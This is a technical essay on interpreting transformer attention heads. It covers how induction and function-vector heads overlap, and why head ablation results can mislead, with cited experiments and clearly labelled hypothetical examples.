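The same experiments help explain why the two measures disagree. After the first few tokens of a text, the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. The token-loss difference is the loss at an early position minus the loss at a late one, so equal damage at both positions cancels out. For example, if an ablation adds 0.2 to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference does not change, even though the model is worse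 at both positions. If it adds 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.2. Removing induction heads therefore tends to change a measure of this kind more than removing function-vector heads does.

Function-vector heads are also a mixed class. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they are to the labels in the examples. Some, the "writers", support the right answer, while others, the "cancellers", work against it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting tested. Removing the whole class therefore understates what the writers contribute, because the gain from removing the cancellers offsets part of the loss from removing the writers. Ranking heads by attention could similarly group heads that copy with heads that suppress copying.

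### Copying words and copying tokens

The studies so far treat induction as one function. Feucht and colleagues divide it in their dual-route model between token induction heads, which copy tokens, and concept induction heads, which copy words. They ranked both kinds by the effect of inserting a head's output rather than by its attention.

To test the groups, Feucht and colleagues gave four models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed them. The models had to supply the last word. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and the ablations replaced the outputs of a growing number of heads with their averages on random documents. In Llama-2-7b, copying nonsense depended on the token copiers and translation on the word copiers. Each group therefore serves as a control for the other, which makes it hard to attribute either loss to general damage.

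Copying a list of ordinary English words still worked after either ablation, because either route was enough. Someone who tested only English copying and removed only the token copiers would get a null result, and might wrongly conclude that those heads play no part in that task.

The separation is incomplete. Removing the word copiers did less damage to the translation of single-token words, so token copiers may help translate them. In OLMo-2-7b, removing word copiers also damaged nonsense copying, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token copiers also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia-6.9b, which had far less training than the other three models. Every model also had a few heads among the top 64 on both rankings. These heads are better candidates for serving two functions than heads that rank fairly high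 on a second score, because both rankings measure a causal effect on the output.

Word copiers and function-vector heads are also related but seem to carry different information. Feucht and colleagues took head outputs from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. With outputs from the word copiers, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". For some pairs of languages, outputs from function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

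Yet in each of the two Llama models, one head came first in both rankings. In Llama-2-7b this was head 14.1, whose word-copying score was about ten times that of the next head. It may carry both the meaning of a word and the task to perform on it, neither of which is literal induction. The experiments moved groups of heads together, so they do not show that head 14.1 itself does both.

### Induction over roles instead of tokens

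Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more abstract kind of induction in Llama3-70B. Their prompts contain random tokens arranged by a rule. With the rule ABA, a prompt might give "fox lamp fox", then "seven rope seven", then "coin tree", and the right answer would be "coin", whereas with ABB it would be "tree". Given two examples, the model got 95% of such cases right. "Coin" and "tree" do not occur in the earlier examples, so the model cannot find the rule by matching them against earlier text.

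Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the role of each token, such as A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills this role in the current example and copy it.

To find symbolic induction heads, they built pairs of prompts that used the same tokens under different rules. They copied one head's output at the last position from one prompt to the other, then measured how far the logits shifted towards the other rule's answer. If the head predicts "the next token plays role B", this should change the answer from "coin" to "tree", even though the head's output carries neither word.

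They then removed heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. As a control, they removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers. The model failed in the same way only after they had removed almost every head. This control is lenient because it selects the heads least likely to matter. Removing random heads from those layers would have been a stricter control.

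The heads' effects on this test had a correlation of only 0.13 with their induction scores, but 0.82 with their function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are disjoint sets, and that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. Both conclusions go somewhat beyond what the correlations show. Most heads in a large model score close to zero on all these measures, so the correlation over all heads can be weak even if a few heads score highly on two of them. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt compared the groups of top-scoring heads instead of relying on correlations over all heads.

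*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests the second conclusion with an intervention in Gemma 2-2B. It builds a function vector for each rule from 29 heads and adds it to prompts that contain no examples. If symbolic induction heads only supply this vector, removing them should not matter once the vector is added.

| Intervention on prompts without examples | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
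|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector added, 9 retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The prediction held for ABB but only partly for ABA, where the seven symbolic induction heads evidently contributed something that the vector did not replace. Removing the retrieval heads did much more damage under both rules, as expected if they act later and turn the rule into a word. Even if all seven symbolic induction heads are among the 29 function-vector heads, the other 22 function-vector heads are not symbolic induction heads. The overlap in this model is therefore evidence of a connection, but the two labels are not interchangeable.

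### Two jobs or correlated scores

A high percentile for induction score does not show that a head does much induction. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had an induction score of 0.3 or more, so a head at the 95th percentile of that model scores below 0.3. If other models have similar distributions, the typical function-vector head does more induction than most heads, but not much. The three heads in GPT-J score 0.31 to 0.56, which is high in absolute terms, so they are better candidates for doing two jobs.

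A head that scores as both an induction head and a function-vector head might still perform only induction. In the prompts that Todd and colleagues used, "A:" comes before every answer. At the final "A:", a head that performs ordinary induction should attend to what followed each earlier "A:", which is an answer. Averaging the head's output over many prompts about capitals would largely cancel out the individual cities, but might preserve the information that the answers were cities. Inserting that average into a shuffled prompt could make the right city more likely, which would raise the head's function-vector score.

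This explanation is an inference from how the score works, and it probably accounts for only part of the effect. Function vectors often promote words of the right type, as when the one for sentiment promotes "positive" and "negative". But Todd and colleagues found that information about the possible answers was not enough to reconstruct a working function vector, so the heads together must supply something more. They did not test the three heads separately.

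The correlation might also arise because some heads change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through eight stages of training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended as top induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout. A former induction head could keep a moderately high induction score because the change was incomplete.

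Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for this history. They favour the one in which induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it, though this does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. In the other, the heads are polysemantic and perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. Removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does substantial damage, which Yin and Steinhardt take as evidence against this second explanation.

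That objection shows that a head can contribute to the task without doing much induction, but it doesn't rule out heads that do both. The falling induction scores are a more direct problem for the polysemantic account. Researchers measure induction on random strings, which contain no solved examples, so a head that switched between the two functions according to context could in principle keep its full score. A decline fits better with a head losing its induction behaviour, though competition between the functions for the same weights could also cause it.

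The typical overlap looks more like a correlation between scores than like heads doing two jobs, but a few heads that score high on both measures remain unexplained. One test would be to fix these heads' attention to the tokens that literal induction predicts they would attend to in few-shot prompts, then recompute their function-vector scores. Induction would be enough to explain the scores if they stayed high, whereas a sharp drop would mean the heads find information about the task in some other way.

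## When an ablation result supports a claim about induction

Researchers who credit a behaviour to induction heads usually argue in three steps:

1. These heads have high induction scores.
2. Removing them harms the behaviour.
3. Therefore, induction produces the behaviour.

The third step also requires that the heads contribute to the behaviour only through induction, which a score on random strings cannot establish. Olsson and colleagues compare ablation to a knockout experiment in biology, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. A gene can affect several traits, and knocking it out removes all of its effects at once. Likewise, if a head continues repeated text and also carries information about a few-shot task, removing it could damage few-shot learning even if induction plays no part.

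### Heads that matter for copying without performing induction

A head can also matter for an induction task without performing induction itself. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, prompted GPT-2 small with four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, so that the model had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on half of the examples and picked the five with the largest effects. On the other half, zeroing one of these heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 5% for other heads from the same layers.

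The five heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. The three in layer 0 cannot perform induction, which requires the output of a head in an earlier layer. Heads such as 5.5 may have missed the top five because several heads perform induction, so removing one does little damage.

The same five heads also mattered for simple addition. Huang tested whether they mattered more for copying than for addition, relative to random heads, and found only weak evidence (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a planned rerun with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that the effect replicates on new examples, but does not claim that it is specific to copying or that the experiments show what the heads compute. The third step of the usual argument includes both of these stronger claims.

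### What distorts the measured damage

The second step can also go wrong, sometimes because of a simple bug. Implementations often store the output matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and multiplying by it mixes the heads' contributions. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of top five heads had no head in common.

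An ablation result also depends on how success is measured. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions. Accuracy on the additions therefore could not fall, and on copying, ablating a head could lower the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. The log-probability of the right answer still varied in both cases.

What an ablation measures depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation can make a head look important merely because later layers rely on its average output, while mean ablation may be less sensitive. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation on reasoning models partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary experiments.

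Self-repair usually makes the damage from ablating a head look smaller, and the amount of repair depends partly on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, the rescaling before the logits amplified what was left on 91% of those tokens. When they used zeros instead, this happened on all of them. On some tokens in other models, the repair exceeded the original effect and the model did better without the head. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the intact model makes little use of a head.

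Ablating a negative head can raise or lower task performance, depending on which other heads are already ablated. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit with outputs from sentences about three unrelated names. Replacing negative head 10.7 alone raised the logit difference by 1.25. The gain was only 0.62 if they had already replaced S-inhibition head 8.6. Replacing head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27 if they had already replaced the name movers.

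### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 80% of a task's questions correctly, and a researcher removes the ten heads with the highest induction scores.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% |
| Ten random heads from the same layers removed | 74% |
| Ten induction-scoring heads removed | 50% |
| The same ten removed, then only their induction attention restored | 62% |

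"Induction attention" here means attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In the last condition, the researcher restores only the part of each head's output that comes from this attention.

Removing the induction-scoring heads lowers performance by 30 percentage points, 24 more than removing random heads does. The researcher can say that performance on this task depends on these ten heads far more than on ten typical heads from the same layers. The 24-point difference is only approximate, because random heads may also contribute to the task and a single random set may be unusual. Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets for this reason.

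Restoring the induction attention is enough to recover 12 of the 30 points when the heads' other work is missing. Some of this recovery may have little to do with induction, since restoring any part of the heads' output brings the model closer to its normal state. The researcher could test this by restoring a similar amount of the heads' attention to other tokens instead.

The result also doesn't show that copying accounts for the 12 points. With their attention restored, the heads move whatever information they read at those tokens, and in IOI the useful information there is a pointer to a name's position. To isolate copying, the researcher would also have to restrict what the heads write.

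The other 18 points could come from a different role of the same heads, from looser matching that the definition of induction attention leaves out, or from work that succeeds only when all parts of the heads are present. These four measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the shares need not add up

The researcher cannot yet conclude that induction accounts for 12/30, or 40%, of what the heads contribute, because accuracy has not been measured when the heads lose only their induction attention. The table shows three possible results of that measurement, which are also invented.

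| Accuracy without induction attention | Loss from removing it | Gain from restoring it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 55% | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| 74% | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The interaction is the difference between the loss and the gain:

interaction = intact − induction only − other work only + neither.

For the second row, that is 80 − 62 − 55 + 50 = 13. The separate gains add up to the 30 points lost only in the first row, where induction recovers 12 and the heads' other work recovers 18. In the second row, induction alone recovers 12 points, the other work alone recovers 5, and the remaining 13 require both. In the third, the separate gains are 12 and 24, which total more than 30 because induction and the other work can partly replace each other.

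Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for single components in transformers, that the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction with the rest of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two extreme cases. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either one is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but removing only one has no effect.

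Head 5.5 is close to the first case in IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, replacing the output of 5.5 did the second most damage. But when they ran the model on a sentence with no repeated name and inserted the head's normal output, the logit difference rose by only 0.02. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would probably have dismissed the head.

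Because heads interact, replacing more of them can do less damage. In the same study, replacing all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is replaced.

Adding up the separate effects of removing heads can still be a useful approximation of their combined effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed different combinations of IOI heads and found that a model that added up separate group effects explained about 75% of the variation in the results. Random heads may interact less than related ones. Gong and colleagues found that removing a random set of heads together did about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which was not true of the name movers and their backups.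 A random control with the same number of heads in the same layers may therefore not match the tested heads in redundancy.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure it, because contributions that add up in logits may not add up in accuracy or probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They generally prefer the logit difference, but it can also mislead. If a model strongly favours the wrong answer, almost any damage that makes it less certain will look like an improvement.

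Crosbie and Shutova's blocking test provides the measurement that the invented example lacks. On word pairs with two labels, blocking only the induction attention lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 17.2 points, while removing the same heads entirely lowered it by 30.0. But they did not test restoring only the induction attention, so the 12.8-point difference may not equal the contribution of the heads' other work.

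### Tests that narrow the claim

Several tests can narrow the claim by removing or preserving only part of what the heads do, or by changing the heads or the text.

| Test | What it isolates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one position | The head's work at one point in a text | Prompts in which each role has a known position |
| Blocking one attention edge | What the head moves between two particular tokens | A rule for which pairs of tokens count as induction |
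| Patching one path | What one component sends to another | Matched prompts and a separate run for each path |
| Preserving one function and deleting the rest | How much of the head's effect that function can supply | A description precise enough to compute |
| Excluding heads that score high on a rival role | The contribution of the remaining heads | A known rival role and a score for it |
| Repeating the test on other text | Whether the damage is specific to one task | Other tasks on which damage would be visible |

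Ablating one position at a time separated three behaviours of head 1.4, but this method cannot separate roles that a head performs at the same position. The result also applies only to the prompts tested.

Blocking an edge is more precise, but the usual method also increases the head's attention to other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the induction target, 0.2 to the first token and 0.1 to another token. The usual block acts before the model scales the weights to sum to 1, so the other two weights rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. The head then writes more than three times as much from those tokens as usual. This may be why, in all 24 of Crosbie and Shutova's comparisons on InternLM2-20B, blocking induction attention did more damage than removing the heads.

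*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* avoids this problem when it removes whole heads, by setting their output to zero after the model has computed attention. A researcher could do the same for a single edge by deleting one attended token's contribution and leaving the other attention weights unchanged.

Path patching can show whether one component acts through another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a head that affects the output directly while a later component merely amplifies its signal. Path patching can distinguish this from a head that acts only through the later component, but ordinary patching cannot.

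Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts can determine whether induction heads appear. Using sentences about three unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found all four IOI induction heads among the 26 most important heads. With sentences that only swapped the names, they would have missed all four if they had ranked heads by the damage from replacing them. These results are for whole heads, but the same problem applies to individual paths.

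The most direct test of a claim about induction is to preserve one function of a head and ablate the rest, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression in head 10.7. For an induction head, this would mean keeping only its attention to induction targets and the resulting rise in those tokens' logits. If the rule for what counts as induction is too strict, loose matches will count as other work, and if it is too generous, almost anything will count as induction. The test also underestimates a function that works only in combination with the head's other outputs, such as the pointer in IOI.

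Excluding heads with a rival role, as Yin and Steinhardt did, means replacing them with heads that have lower induction scores. The second group may therefore do less induction overall, which would also reduce the damage from ablating it. Reporting the average induction score of both groups would help readers judge this. Heads with a rival role that nobody has thought of will also remain in the group.

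Repeating the test on other text is the easiest check because it needs no new theory of what the heads do. Testing head 10.2 of GPT-2 small only on copied digits would have missed its effect on link characters. The most informative result is a large effect on one task and a small effect on another that is equally easy to disrupt. Differences in text length can confuse this comparison, because the results in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* suggest that the same induction heads may look more important on longer texts.

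To support a claim about induction, it helps to run the edge test in both directions, first deleting only the induction attention and then restoring only that attention. If both interventions have large effects on a measure such as the logit difference, tested on text not used to choose the heads, it is hard to argue that the attention is incidental. The researcher would still need to check what information the attention carries.

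### When a class label is good enough

The label "induction head" is still useful despite these objections, because a label can name a head's main role even if the head also does other things, much as Olah argues. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien criticises how people use the term, but even he thinks the two-head circuit is probably the best short description of the induction heads in a two-layer model. He doubts only that it covers everything they do.

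He also suggests that Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose a continuous definition, so that a high score would be a starting point for studying a head. A continuous score allows a better experiment than a cut-off. A researcher could remove groups of heads from different parts of the ranking and check whether the damage rises with the induction score. A close relation would support the claim about induction, although another role that correlates with the score could produce the same pattern.

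An ablation result can support a claim about induction even if the ablated heads have other roles, as long as those roles contribute nothing to the behaviour under study. If an induction head also links the two halves of years such as 1776, that role should make little difference on a task without years. Researchers can check for such roles by looking at where the heads attend on the prompts in their experiment.

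An ablation result is strong support for a claim about induction when the behaviour is literal repetition, because that is close to what the induction score measures. The support is weaker for few-shot learning, because some high-scoring heads may also carry information about the task, and they would do so on the same prompts researchers use to test few-shot learning. For few-shot learning, it is safer to say that performance depends on heads with high induction scores.

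### The 2026 review's claims about function and scale

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review by Mason Kadem and Rong Zheng, similarly argues that if researchers cannot isolate a head's function, ablation shows that the head is important but not what it does. This is right when researchers remove a whole head and measure one task.

Some ablation results do provide evidence about what a head does. In an example from the review, removing heads associated with countries made a model worse at geography questions but did not reduce its accuracy on other topics. This is some evidence of the heads' function, but it doesn't show how they perform it. Tests that remove or preserve a single part of a head's work can reveal more.

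The review states some other claims too confidently. It credits Olsson and colleagues with showing that removing induction heads selectively impairs few-shot learning, but their ablations measured the token-loss difference instead. It also describes head 9.9 of GPT-2 small as suppressing the right answer in IOI, although that head is a name mover.

The review says that polysemanticity appears to grow with scale because larger models fit more functions into each head, but it gives no data or citation for the trend. A single example, head 1.4, cannot show a trend. Superposition theory does not establish one either, since larger models also have more heads to spread the functions across.

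Yin and Steinhardt provide some relevant measurements, although they did not set out to count roles. Induction scores varied little with size across their twelve models. The highest score rose slightly in larger models, and the average among the top 2% of heads fell slightly. Function-vector scores showed no clear trend. These results do not support the review's claim, but they cannot refute it, because a head could gain roles that neither score measures. A direct test would be to select heads by the same rule in several sizes of one model family and use the same method to count their roles on ordinary text.
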